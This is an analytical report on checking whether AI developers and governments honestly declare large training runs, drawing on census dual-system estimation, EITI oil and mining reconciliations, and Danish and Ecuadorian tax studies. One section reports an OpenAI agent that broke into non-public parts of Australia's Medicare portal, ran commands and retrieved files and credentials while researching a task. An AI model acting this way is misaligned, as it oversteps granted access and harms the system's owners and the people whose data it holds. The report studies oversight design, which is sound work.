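Modern censuses use the same calculation on a much larger scale. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) explains that the US Census Bureau follows its count with a separate survey of sample areas and matches the people in the survey to those in the census. The 2020 census missed an estimated 5.8 per cent of people in households. In England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics' 2021 count was 97 per cent of its final population estimate.

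The Census Bureau takes care to keep its two sources independent. Survey staff build their own address list in the field instead of using the census's, so an address missing from the census list can still turn up in the survey. A government's register of data centres could serve the same purpose, provided the government didn't compile it from developers' filings.

The method needs accurate lists as well as independent ones. *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (2020) sets out the other conditions, including a population that stays the same between the two counts, no false entries and perfect matching. Small mistakes can change the estimate a lot. If the body failed to pair 3 of the 30 shared runs, it would estimate a total of 53 and about 4 hidden runs instead of 2. If it removed 3 of the states' 36 entries because they were really data centres serving customers, the estimated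 total would fall to 44, with 1 hidden run.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

The calculation assumes that states are as likely to find runs that developers omit as runs that developers report. If both tend to miss the same runs, the overlap between their lists makes the states' coverage look better than it is, so the estimated total is too low. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) notes that this positive dependence is common in health and population data.

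Two lists can be dependent even if nobody copies or colludes. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) describes how this happens when some cases are less likely than others to appear on either list, a problem that census statisticians call correlation bias. Suppose there are 60 training runs, 40 at large sites, where each party independently reports 90 per cent, and 20 at small sites, where each reports only 30 per cent. On average, each list would contain 42 runs, with about 34 on both. The formula would give a total of about 52, which implies about 2 hidden runs, when there are really about 10.

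The Census Bureau deals with this by making separate estimates for groups that are easier or harder to count, such as homeowners and renters. Doing the same for large and small sites would give the correct totals of 40 and 20, on average. But only about 2 runs at small sites would appear on both lists, so chance could change the estimate a great deal. If each list had 6 of these runs and they shared 3, the estimate would be 12. If they shared just 1, it would be 36. A study of HIV registers, *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population*, had the same problem of low overlap, which makes estimates unstable and their margins of error wide.

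Even in the first example, with 30 shared runs, the estimate is imprecise. A standard formula for sampling error gives a total between about 45 and 51, with 95 per cent confidence. Since the body has already seen 46, the number of hidden runs could be from zero to about five. This range allows only for chance, and dependence adds further error.

Comparing the two lists can't show how dependent they are, because that would require knowing about the runs missing from both. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* therefore stresses the design of the lists, since statisticians can't verify independence afterwards. Outside information can help. For the 1990 census, the U.S. Census Bureau used expected ratios of men to women as a check and found significantly higher undercounts of adult men than the usual method had given. Those running an AI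 registry might similarly use chip sales to check whether the known runs and other declared work could plausibly have used all the chips sold.

Adding a third list doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) studied three English lists of problem drug users, from treatment, arrests and probation, which together contained 192,551 people. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly, yet their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000 because each made different assumptions about how the lists were related.

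One cause was that the agencies referred people to one another. Someone the police refer to a clinic appears on both lists, but the second appearance doesn't help show how many people both lists missed. Jones and colleagues call such people "precaptured". A government that copies runs from developers' filings would create the same problem. In the registry where developers reported 40 runs and states reported 36, suppose the states added the 10 runs that only developers had reported. The states' list would grow to 46, all 40 of the developers' runs would be on both lists, and the formula would give 40 × 46 / 40 = 46. The estimated number of hidden runs would fall from 2 to zero without any new evidence about them.

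Dual-system estimation cannot detect runs that a developer and its government have agreed to hide. It assumes that every run has some chance of appearing on each list, and these runs have none. If 8 such runs existed in addition to the 48 in the example, the lists would still contain 40 and 36 runs, with 30 on both, and the estimate would still be 48. If every developer and government agreed in advance on what to report, the two lists would be identical and the estimate of hidden runs would be zero, as it would be if they had reported every run.

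## What happened when companies and governments both reported oil and mining payments?

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) is the closest working precedent for reporting by both developers and states. This voluntary scheme began in the early 2000s, when few governments published what they earned from oil, gas and minerals. Companies disclose what they paid a government, the government discloses what it received, and an independent administrator, usually an accounting firm, compares the two. More than 50 countries have taken part. Most of the differences were bookkeeping errors, though a few amounted to tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. EITI no longer requires every country to make the comparison.

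### From templates to a published report

In each country, a committee of government officials, companies and civil society groups runs the process. Under the EITI Standard, each group chooses its own representatives, and the civil society members must be independent of the government and the companies.

The committee first sets a materiality threshold, the size above which a payment matters enough to compare. The Standard counts a payment as material if omitting or misstating it could significantly affect how complete the disclosures are. This threshold serves the same purpose as the reporting threshold for training runs. As a safeguard, EITI also normally requires the government to publish its total revenue from the sector, so readers can work out how much of that revenue the comparison covers. A government could similarly tell an AI registry the total capacity of its large data centres,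 and the international body could then see how much of that capacity the reported runs account for.

Draft terms of reference from EITI (2024) describe the usual procedure. The administrator sends a standard form, called a reporting template, to each company and government agency above the threshold. They return it directly to the administrator, with a statement from senior management that the figures are consistent with their audited accounts. The administrator compares the two sets of figures and contacts both parties about any difference larger than the committee's chosen margin of error. It asks for more data until it can explain the difference or has to record it as unresolved. After the committee has commented on a draft, it publishes the final report, which names any company or agency that failed to follow the procedure.

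The administrator doesn't usually audit the underlying payments. In the Philippines' first report, the accounting firm said that it had carried out neither an audit nor a review and gave no assurance about the figures. But Anwar Ravat, an accountant whom EITI hired to review the system, found that almost everyone involved believed the administrator's work certified the data as reliable.

A match also doesn't show that a company paid what it owed. Suppose a company owes $100 million in tax but exaggerates its costs and pays $60 million. If the government records $60 million, the two reports match. Global Witness' *Finding the Missing Millions* recommends comparing the actual payment with the expected one, but warns that a gap between them isn't proof of wrongdoing. Matching reports on a training run would have the same limit, since both could correctly state the size of a run that broke a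 safety rule.

### The Philippines' small gap

The Philippines' first comparison covered payments for 2012. According to PH-EITI's *Philippine Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative Report 2014* (2014), companies reported paying 53.6 billion pesos and government agencies reported receiving 50.8 billion. The difference was 2.83 billion pesos, or about $64 million. After the administrator checked the supporting documents, 58.2 million pesos remained unexplained, about 0.1 per cent of the payments it had confirmed.

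This figure understates the discrepancies because it is a net figure, so cases where companies reported more than an agency did partly cancel out cases where they reported less. Ignoring sign, the unexplained differences for each agency add up to P491 million, or about 0.9 per cent. Some companies did much worse. Rapu-Rapu Minerals, a mining company, had an unexplained difference of P103 million, more than the net figure for the whole country. An AI registry should therefore publish, or at least calculate, its discrepancies run by run, because a small national total could hide a serious mismatch.

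Almost 90 per cent of the original gap came from a single tax, on profits that oil and gas companies send to their parent companies. The companies reported P4.07 billion of it and the tax bureau reported P1.54 billion, and the administrator resolved the whole difference. Such gaps often arose because the companies used accrual accounting, which records a payment when it falls due, while the government used cash accounting, which records it when the money arrives. If a company owes tax for December and pays it in January, the two reports put the same payment in different years. Basa, in *Mining, oil tax collection in 2012 short by P2.87B*, quotes an accountant on the project who explained the early figures this way. Developers and governments would produce the same kind of false alarm if they disagreed about when a training run began or which phases belong to it.

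The National Commission on Indigenous Peoples, which handles royalties owed to indigenous communities, reported only P34 million in payments from companies that said they had paid P343 million. In this case, the companies' filings exposed gaps in the government's records. The commission had no central database, so its head office lacked its regional offices' records. Even after the administrator's work, P52 million remained unexplained, about one and a half times what the commission had originally reported.

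The comparison could not check companies that did not report. Only 36 of the 52 companies in its scope filed in time. Those 36 earned about 85 per cent of the income of all 52, but the missing companies included the country's dominant coal producer, which declined to take part, according to Rappler's *Discrepancy in revenue from extraction firms less than 1%*.

Philippine tax law made this worse by barring the tax bureau from disclosing a company's payments without the company's written consent. Of the 16 companies that didn't file, 10 also withheld consent. A company could therefore keep its tax payments out of both reports. This is an extreme case of the correlated omissions that make it hard to estimate the number of hidden training runs. An AI registry would have the same problem if a confidentiality law let a developer block its government's declaration.

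According to PH-EITI, the difference between what oil and gas producers and government agencies reported had fallen to zero by the Philippines' fourth report. The companies and agencies may have learned to count payments the same way, or they may have begun to agree on their figures before filing. A difference of zero is consistent with either explanation.

### Large gaps in Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo

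Other countries had more trouble. According to a post from EITI, Nigeria's 2005 report had more than $800 million in unresolved differences. The government also claimed that the state-owned oil company, the Nigerian National Petroleum Corporation, owed it $4.7 billion for crude oil sold within the country. The company replied that the government owed it $1.7 billion in subsidies. Careful bookkeeping could not have settled this dispute over what each side owed, but the comparison did put both claims on the record.

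In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the government received $771 million from oil and mining companies over 2008 and 2009, and EITI reported significant unexplained differences between the companies' figures and the government's. In a separate case, the Congolese branch of EITI spent six months trying to trace more than $88 million that mining companies had paid to a government revenue agency. The agency gave no proof that it had passed the money to the treasury, according to VOA, and a minister promised a judicial enquiry.

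The Congolese case is the best argument in EITI's record for a second report. If the money never reached the treasury, the treasury's accounts would not have shown it, so an auditor reading only those accounts would probably have found nothing wrong. The payments that the companies reported showed that there was money to look for.

A government's figures come from several agencies and can be checked against one another. The Congo and Chad have used a procedure for doing this, according to slides from EITI (2024). A state declaration about AI would also draw on several offices, such as those that license chip exports and those that approve power connections. Comparing their records before filing could reveal a missing data centre without help from the developer.

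### Why EITI moved away from matching

In 2018, EITI's board commissioned a review of how well the comparisons worked. *Independent Review of EITI Reports and Reconciliation Reports* (Ravat, 2019) examined 30 country reports and found that the procedures were broadly adequate, but that administrators spent much of their effort on minor amounts and on clerical or timing errors. The reissued version, *Bridging the gap* (Ravat, 2020), adds that differences very rarely had a substantive cause. Committees had set their materiality thresholds too low, so administrators often compared 20 to 30 kinds of payment for 50 to 100 companies, including some very small payments.

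The sample omitted Nigeria and Iraq, whose reports had an unusual format. Nigeria's unresolved differences were among the largest that EITI had ever found, so the finding that errors were trivial applies to the sampled countries and may understate the errors elsewhere. Ravat also found that in a few countries with very weak institutions, administrators relied almost entirely on comparing the two sets of reports to judge whether the data was reliable.

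Hiring an administrator cost an average of $100,000 to $125,000 per report, or $4 million to $5 million a year for all countries together. This excludes the time that companies and agencies spent filling in templates, which nobody had measured. The fees are tiny compared with the revenue at stake. Nigeria's $800 million equals 160 years of fees at $5 million a year, although an unresolved difference is not money recovered. But a country that finds only typing errors year after year gets little for even a modest fee, and the money comes from national budgets and foreign donors who have other uses for it.

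Delay was as serious a complaint as cost. On average, reports came out about 18 months after the financial year ended, no faster than in 2014. All the reports issued in 2018 that Ravat reviewed covered 2016 or earlier. Funding problems still cause delays. In June 2026, Nigeria told EITI that its report for 2024 would not be ready until October because funding to hire an administrator had come late, according to ThisDay's *Nigeria Risks EITI Sanction as Board Declines 12-month Validation Extension Request* (2026).

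Ravat also points out that in the early 2000s, a company's record of a tax payment and the government's record of receiving it were separate documents. With online filing, they are often the same electronic entry, so comparing them can't reveal a discrepancy. A state declaration copied from developers' filings would likewise provide no check on those filings.

He proposed that countries be free to stop matching company and government figures and to compile reports mainly from government data, with checks on how well the government audits itself. This makes sense where a country's auditors are trustworthy, but elsewhere it removes the report that could have contradicted the government.

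During the Covid-19 pandemic, EITI let countries try alternatives to a full comparison of company and government figures, and Germany and Mauritania tested one based on risk. In December 2024, D-EITI (2024), the German branch, announced that the EITI board had made this a standard procedure. Under the draft terms of reference, the committee first studies how companies and agencies control and audit their accounts. It then uses figures such as production and income to estimate expected revenue, and compares the estimate with what the government reports. Only companies or payments that look risky get further checks, which can include a full comparison of both sides' figures.

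The change happened both because the checks were expensive and because they found little. These reasons are hard to separate, since whether a check is too expensive depends on how much it finds. When the board agreed criteria for new terms of reference, EITI said it wanted reporting to be cheaper, faster and more accessible. But according to the 2024 slides, most countries still used reconciliation, backed by statements from management.

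The current Standard, from 2023, calls for disclosure of company payments "and/or" government revenues. Companies that make material payments must still report them, unless the committee has agreed that one side's disclosure is enough. The figures must be broken down by project, company, government agency and type of payment, and be no older than the second-to-last complete financial year. Each committee must assess whether government revenues are credibly and independently audited, and must either choose a checking procedure that the board has endorsed or ask the board's permission to deviate. The default under the Standard is for governments and companies to publish the data routinely on their own websites, with EITI reports filling the gaps. EITI says the board expects to consider the next revision in late 2028.

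### Did it reduce corruption?

Research is divided on whether the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) helped the countries that joined. *Energy Governance, Transnational Rules, and the Resource Curse* (Sovacool, Walter and colleagues, 2016) found that, on most measures of governance and development, the first 16 countries to comply fully with EITI's rules did no better after complying than before, and no better than other countries. *Corruption and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* (Papyrakis, Rieger and Gilberthorpe, 2017) found that corruption tends to grow over time in mineral-rich countries, and that EITI membership gave some protection against this.

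Both results are hard to interpret, because governments choose whether to join, and those that do may already be more willing to reform. Corruption indices also rely heavily on perceptions. The main problem is that membership also brings published contracts, licence registers and a formal role for civil society, so neither study can isolate the effect of comparing payments. The effect on revenue is just as hard to establish, because resolving a difference usually means correcting a form, which brings in no extra tax.

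### How far do training runs resemble payments?

The company that makes a payment and the agency that receives it both record it for their own accounts, which is why the Philippine administrator could resolve a difference of P2.5 billion on a single tax. A training run transfers nothing to the state, so the government has a record only if it sought one, and its figure for the size of the run is an estimate. An unexplained difference of 1 per cent is a reasonable goal for tax payments, but two estimates of a run's FLOP made in good faith can differ by a factor of two.

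The interests also differ. A company that has paid its taxes wants credit for them, and a treasury wants to collect what it's owed, so each has some reason to contradict the other. If an official steals a payment, the company's receipt could expose the theft. With a training run, a government may gain nothing from correcting a developer's omission, and it may prefer that foreign rivals not learn of the run. A compute provider's bill to a developer is more like an oil payment, because the provider wants to charge for every hour of chip time and the developer doesn't want to pay for hours it didn't use.

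EITI also depends on publicity. It has no inspectors, and its main sanction is suspending a country. Its reports matter because journalists, legislators and campaigners can read them, and campaigners sit on the committees that produce them. An AI registry would probably keep most entries confidential to protect trade secrets and national security, so it would need some power to investigate in place of public pressure. It would also have to work much faster, because a comparison that took 18 months would arrive long after a 90-day training run had ended and the model had gone into use.

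The AI registry's task would be easier in one respect, because it would have less to compare. If 50 to 100 companies each report 20 to 30 kinds of payment, an EITI administrator may have to compare 1,000 to 3,000 figures. A registry with a high threshold might receive reports on a few dozen runs a year and could investigate every discrepancy.

This check works only if developers file reports. The United States, home to many of the largest AI developers, once took part in EITI, but most of its oil, gas and mining companies refused to disclose their taxes. POGO's *United States Expected to Fail International Transparency Test* reported that the government had met seven of the eight main requirements but expected to fail because of the companies' refusal. The United States withdrew in November 2017. Unless a law requires AI developers to file, an international body could face the same refusals.

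## Why would a developer report too little, and does a second report deter it?

Developers have commercial and legal reasons to leave a run out of a report or give too low a figure. This is harder to catch than a refusal to report, which leaves a visible gap, as it did when the American oil companies refused to disclose their taxes. Research on tax suggests that a second report strongly deters underreporting of facts that the second party records itself, but only weakly deters other underreporting.

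### What a developer could gain

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues name four worries that could keep a developer from sharing safety information with governments and other companies. It might lose trade secrets to competitors, damage its reputation, expose itself to lawsuits, or report honestly while its competitors don't. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, a developer to which these worries apply.

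The registry entries would contain no code or model design, but they could give away a company's plans. A rival that learned the start date, the number of chips and the expected FLOP could work out roughly when the model would be ready. If it could also guess the amount of training data, it could estimate the model's size. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, even basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other strategically sensitive information. Keeping the registry confidential helps only if developers trust the international body's security.

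A filing also creates a dated record of what the company knew. A regulator could use it to show that a model fell under a particular rule, and someone suing the company could ask a court for it. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety tests might lead some developers to test less rigorously. A duty to disclose compute could similarly lead a developer to keep poor records so it could truthfully say it didn't know the total.

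A developer has a reason to underreport if a report triggers a review that delays training. Suppose it rents 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each. Every idle day would cost it $2.4 million, so a 30-day review would cost $72 million and give its competitors a month to gain on it. MIRI's draft treaty could cause a lot of delay because inspectors must approve each reported run, whereas a registry that only records runs would cause none.

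Developers are less willing to accept any of these burdens when they doubt that their rivals are reporting. If every developer reports, each loses some secrecy and time, but none falls behind the others. A developer that suspects its rivals of hiding runs may hide its own, even if it would prefer that everyone reported.

### Why it might report everything anyway

The most obvious reason for a developer to report too little is to avoid a penalty. The EU can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which is $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion.

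Reputation matters too, because much of what developers tell governments about safety is hard to check. If the body caught a company hiding one run, officials would have reason to doubt its other filings and its safety claims. A large run also involves many employees and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it, so the company can't count on keeping it secret.

Some developers may also want a registry because it would bind their competitors. A company that already follows strict rules loses less business if its competitors must follow them too, and a registry would help it check whether they do. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting of AI-related incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). This is weak evidence of what they would do about training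 runs. A company gives up little by telling an inquiry that it supports a law, and OpenAI was there to explain why it had taken so long to report a breach.

### Under-reporting as interpretation

A developer that lies in a filing could be exposed by its own documents. Interpreting the rules in a way that lets it report less is safer, and the people who choose that interpretation may sincerely think it is correct.

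A developer could treat one long project as several smaller runs, or classify part of it as research that the rules exempt. It could date the start of the run from the final pass over the data instead of from the earlier work, which might move the run into a later reporting period. It could also say that a subsidiary, a contractor or a joint venture trained the model, so that no single company reports the whole project. Each of these claims can be right in some cases, which makes them hard to challenge.

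Loose rules make it easier for a developer to report too little. Kolt and colleagues note that Executive Order 14110 required "information, reports, or records" about training without specifying exactly what they must contain. They also ask whether a developer should have to report at a fixed time, such as some weeks before deployment, or once a model reaches a certain level of capability or risk. A capability or risk threshold is harder to define, so it gives the developer more discretion over when it must report.

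A state declaration can expose a developer's convenient reading of the rules, because the government would list the whole period of chip use, whatever the company called it. But when the body asks about the discrepancy, the developer can cite its reading as an explanation. The body must then show that the reading was unreasonable, which is harder than showing that a number was false. A convenient reading therefore protects a developer more from punishment than from detection. The body could reduce this protection by settling definitions in advance and requiring each developer to state any doubtful reading in its filing.

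### How OpenAI reported the Medicare breach

The best recent evidence of how a developer reports bad news comes from a security incident rather than a training run. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Gibson (2026) recounts in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to research spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it got into non-public parts of the portal, ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

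Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in New York that the breach arose from a task on 18 June and that OpenAI gave no notice until 10 September, 84 days later (*Press conference*, 2026). He said the company took "way too long" and then gave notice through a public mailbox. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the delay utterly unacceptable but the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

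OpenAI did not know about the breach for much of that time. It found the activity during a review of old training and evaluation records that it began after another incident in July. According to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), its security team had documented the breach by 12 August and emailed the agency that runs the portal 29 days after that date. The government also added some delay. Agency staff first looked at the email about 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

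OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better. A week later, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. Waiting for more facts is a more ordinary reason for late reporting than secrecy or fear of lawsuits. It would apply to training runs too, because a developer that is still working out how much compute a run used can always find a reason to wait for a better figure.

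OpenAI's account also changed. In an email on 10 September, the company wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. In its statement of 28 September, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learned more in between, but its first report understated what had happened, and the Australian agency needed its own investigation to check that report.

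Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. If an international body had been comparing reports from the company and the Australian government, it would have found no discrepancy for 84 days, because neither had reported anything. But OpenAI did disclose a breach that the government had not noticed, so developers do not always admit only what others can already see.

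Ignorance would be a much weaker excuse for a missing training run. OpenAI had to search the records of billions of agent evaluation and training runs to find the breach, but a run on 50,000 chips is a planned project with a budget. If such a run were missing from a filing, somebody probably chose to leave it out.

### What Danish taxpayers hide

Tax authorities have compared people's own reports with somebody else's for decades, and economists have measured the effect. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative random sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. In the first year, the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

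The audits let the researchers compare income that only the taxpayer reports to the tax authority with income that a third party also reports, as an employer does with wages. The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* gives an evasion rate of 37 per cent for income that only the taxpayer reported and 0.3 per cent for income that a third party also reported.

Third parties reported 95 per cent of all income. These figures imply that Danes hid only about 2 per cent of their income overall, and that nearly nine-tenths of the hidden income was in the 5 per cent that third parties did not report. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) attributes Denmark's low evasion more to third-party reports than to taxpayers' moral reluctance to cheat.

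Researchers randomised the audits and letters but not which income had a third-party report, so the large gap between 0.3 and 37 per cent may partly reflect other differences between people, such as whether they run their own businesses. Auditors also miss some hidden income, probably more of it where they have no second record.

In the randomised part of the study, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010, working paper) found that people whom the tax authority had audited declared substantially more self-reported income the next year. The threatening letters also raised declared income, and raised it more when they stated a higher chance of an audit. These results support the narrower conclusion that people responded to how likely they thought detection was. A government that gathers its own evidence about data centres should therefore tell developers that it does, even if it keeps the evidence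 secret until both reports are in.

The Danish case applies imperfectly to training runs, because a government can only estimate a run's FLOP. The closest equivalent to an employer's wage report is the government's count of chips or record of electricity use, and misreporting either would be about as risky for a developer as lying about a salary is for a taxpayer.

### What Ecuadorian firms did when caught

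Ecuador's tax authority had good second reports but struggled to act on them. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studies the authority's first large-scale campaign to use such reports. The authority could estimate a firm's sales by adding up what its customers said they had bought from it, and could add customs, bank and credit-card data. These sources miss some sales, so the estimate was usually a minimum.

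In 24 per cent of all corporate tax filings, firms declared less revenue than third parties reported. In 2011 and 2012, the tax authority sent almost 8,000 notices asking firms with such discrepancies to correct returns they had already filed. Because the sales were long past, the notices could change only what firms reported.

Only 10 to 20 per cent of the firms that were sent notices filed an amended return. Some notices never reached the right person, and the authority had limited legal power to prosecute firms that didn't comply.

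Firms that responded raised their declared revenue a great deal. In the two later rounds, the notice included the authority's own revenue figure, and 36 per cent of the firms that amended their returns declared exactly that amount. On average, firms in these rounds added 93 cents of revenue for every dollar of discrepancy, compared with 36 cents in the first round, when the notice didn't give the figure. Many firms seem to have reported as much as they thought the authority could prove.

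The firms then raised their costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue, so their taxable profit barely changed. A firm that added $100,000 of revenue would typically add $96,000 of costs, leaving $4,000 more profit. Ecuadorian firms gave 15 per cent of their profit to employees and paid 25 per cent tax on the rest, so this firm's tax bill would rise by $850, compared with $21,250 if it had not changed its costs.

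Firms most often put the new costs under "Other Administrative Costs", a line that the authority could do little to check. Carrillo and colleagues doubt that the original returns were honest mistakes, since 28 per cent of the notified firms had declared no revenue. But some of the added costs may have been real. The authority tended to audit firms with low profit relative to their revenue, so a firm that hid sales had reason to hide costs too and look like a smaller business. It could then declare those costs when it had to admit the sales.

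The authority chose which firms to notify partly by the size of the discrepancy, so the average firm might have behaved better. But Carrillo and colleagues cite research that found a similar pattern outside Ecuador, in Philippine customs, where a crackdown on one way of avoiding duty led importers to use another.

For training runs, misreporting would probably shift to figures that only the developer can supply. Since the government counts chips and days, a developer that wanted to report a smaller total would do better to claim that much of the computation went to abandoned research. In the earlier example of a 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP run, the developer could list all 50,000 chips and all 100 days, attribute half of the computation to abandoned research, and report 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the model. The filing would still match everything the government had measured.

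A separate line for abandoned work would help explain honest differences, but it would also be a good place to hide compute, so the body should spend more effort checking that line than the chip count. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that third-party reporting ultimately depends on being able to audit what the third parties don't report. In an AI registry, this would mean checking a sample of training logs, especially when a developer reports a large share of its compute on lines with no second source.

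### When does hiding a run stop paying?

A simple condition brings the incentives together. Let G be what a developer gains by hiding a run, p the chance that the body detects it, and F the penalty, including any loss of reputation. If the penalty always follows detection, honest reporting pays when:

G < p × F

Suppose that hiding a run is worth $60 million to a developer and the penalty is $300 million. Honest reporting pays only if the chance of detection is above 20 per cent. If inspectors and whistleblowers would uncover 10 per cent of hidden runs without any state declaration, the expected penalty is $30 million, so hiding the run pays.

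A state declaration raises the body's chance of detecting a hidden run. In the earlier example, the state listed 70 per cent of the runs that developers omitted when the two parties' omissions were independent, and 24 per cent when the correlation between them was 0.5. The body misses a hidden run only if the state declaration and the other checks both miss it. If the other checks have a 0.9 chance of missing the run and are unrelated to the declaration, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.73 in the independent case and 1 − 0.9 × 0.76 ≈ 0.32 in the correlated one. All the numbers in this table are invented.

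| State declaration | Gain from hiding | Penalty | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Does hiding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | $300 million | 10% | $30 million | Yes |
| Independent | $60 million | $300 million | 73% | $219 million | No |
| Correlation of 0.5 | $60 million | $300 million | 32% | $95 million | No |
| Copied from the developer | $60 million | $300 million | 10% | $30 million | Yes |

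The second report changes only the chance of detection, so the gain and the penalty are the same in every row. If the gain were $400 million, hiding the run would be profitable even if detection were certain. Developers may therefore be hardest to deter from hiding their most valuable runs, unless the penalty grows with the value of the run.

A higher penalty could in principle replace the second report. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, a penalty above $600 million would deter this developer. But laws often cap fines, and the body would hesitate to impose a huge one when honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Punishing honest mistakes would also weaken the deterrent, because honest developers would risk the penalty too. If discrepancies appeared in 80 per cent of misreported runs and 30 per cent of honest ones, and the body fined developers for every discrepancy, misreporting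 would raise the chance of a fine by only 50 percentage points.

The condition also fails if detection doesn't lead to punishment, as in Ecuador. If the body penalised only one in five of the hidden runs it detected, the expected penalty with an independent state declaration would fall from $219 million to about $44 million. Hiding the run would be profitable again, even though the body would detect almost three-quarters of hidden runs.

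A developer's chance of being caught understating a run's size depends on how much it understates. Carrillo and colleagues assume in their model that the chance of detection jumps once a firm declares less revenue than third parties reported. In an AI registry, it would jump once the developer's figure fell below the state's by more than the tolerance. A developer that knew the state's figure could stay just within the tolerance, much as many Ecuadorian firms declared exactly the revenue in the notice. Sealing both reports until the deadline makes this harder, because the developer has to guess how low it can go and may understate by less to be safe.

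A developer has more to gain from hiding a run if its rivals hide theirs, because it would fall behind by reporting honestly. Suppose that hiding a run is worth $60 million if rivals report honestly, but $120 million if they don't. With an expected penalty of $95 million, each developer reports if it trusts the others and hides its run if it doesn't, so either belief could be self-fulfilling. With an expected penalty of $219 million, it reports whatever it believes about them. A second report that covers every developer could therefore remove a reason for mistrust that one company's promises can't remove.

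Kolt and colleagues propose several measures that would change the gain or the penalty rather than the chance of detection. Protecting developers from lawsuits arising from a filing and keeping commercially sensitive details from competitors would make hiding less attractive. They also propose sharing safety information only with developers that contribute their own, so a company that stayed out would lose access to it. Finally, developers could pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. This would avoid part of Ecuador's problem, since a company that ignored a notice would already have paid.

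## Why would a state shield its own developer, and what if the two conceal together?

A state's report deters a developer from hiding a run only if the state is willing to contradict the developer. Governments often have reasons not to contradict a large domestic company. European authorities, for example, let carmakers exceed diesel emissions limits on the road for years. If a state leaves out a run that the developer reports, comparing the two reports reveals the state's omission. If both agree to leave it out, their reports match, and the international body has to find the run some other way.

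### What a government gains by shielding a developer

Strategic advantage is probably the strongest motive. A government that sees AI as a race may not want its rivals to know how large its leading company's next model will be, or which data centre is training it. It may also fear that the body will delay a run it wants finished.

A leading developer also pays taxes, employs people and attracts investment in data centres and power plants, and companies remind governments of this when rules threaten them. European carmakers warned that new CO₂ limits exposed them to more than €13 billion in fines and threatened the industry's existence. The European Commission then proposed giving them more time by judging them on a three-year average, as Euronews (2025) reported. The Commission stands above national governments, so an international body for AI might also give in to similar pressure.

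Governments are also customers of AI developers. If a country's intelligence analysts rely on a company's models, a declaration that led to restrictions on the company would hurt the analysts as well.

Regulators may also depend on the companies they oversee. The main American agency for testing advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. All of them are voluntary, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. CAISI therefore has a reason not to embarrass a company that could withdraw its cooperation. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order. That left outsiders with less to check, though it doesn't show that anyone was shielding a company.

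### Why it might declare the run anyway

A government may distrust its own developers. The June order encourages developers to give agencies up to 30 days' access to a model before release, so that the agencies can judge whether it would help cyber attackers more than defenders. Relations with Anthropic have been particularly bad. According to Asia Society, the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic, and the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the company's Fable 5 model. Officials who distrust a developer this much are unlikely to lie for it as a favour, though they might still lie to mislead a rival country.

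A government also wants to know what other countries are training. If the United States hides a run and China finds out, China has an excuse to stop declaring its own. A state therefore has more to lose by hiding a run if it values the other side's declarations, and less if it thinks the other side is already cheating.

A state that conceals a large project risks getting caught. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can use satellites and intelligence to broadly track each other's investment in computing and power. A false declaration about a very large data centre could therefore embarrass the government that made it.

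Domestic politics can also favour honesty. A country with several leading developers can't easily hide one company's run without angering those that reported theirs.

### How European authorities policed their carmakers

A national authority must approve a new car model before it goes on sale in the EU, and the approval is valid in every member state. For diesel cars, the authorities relied on a laboratory test with a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that recognised a test and switched on the full emissions controls only during the test. Regulators call such software a defeat device.

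The cheating was discovered in the United States, where the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, tested three diesel cars on ordinary streets and highways. According to ICCT's *Ten Years After Dieselgate*, the Volkswagen Jetta and Passat emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused Volkswagen in September 2015, and the scandal eventually cost the company more than $34 billion.

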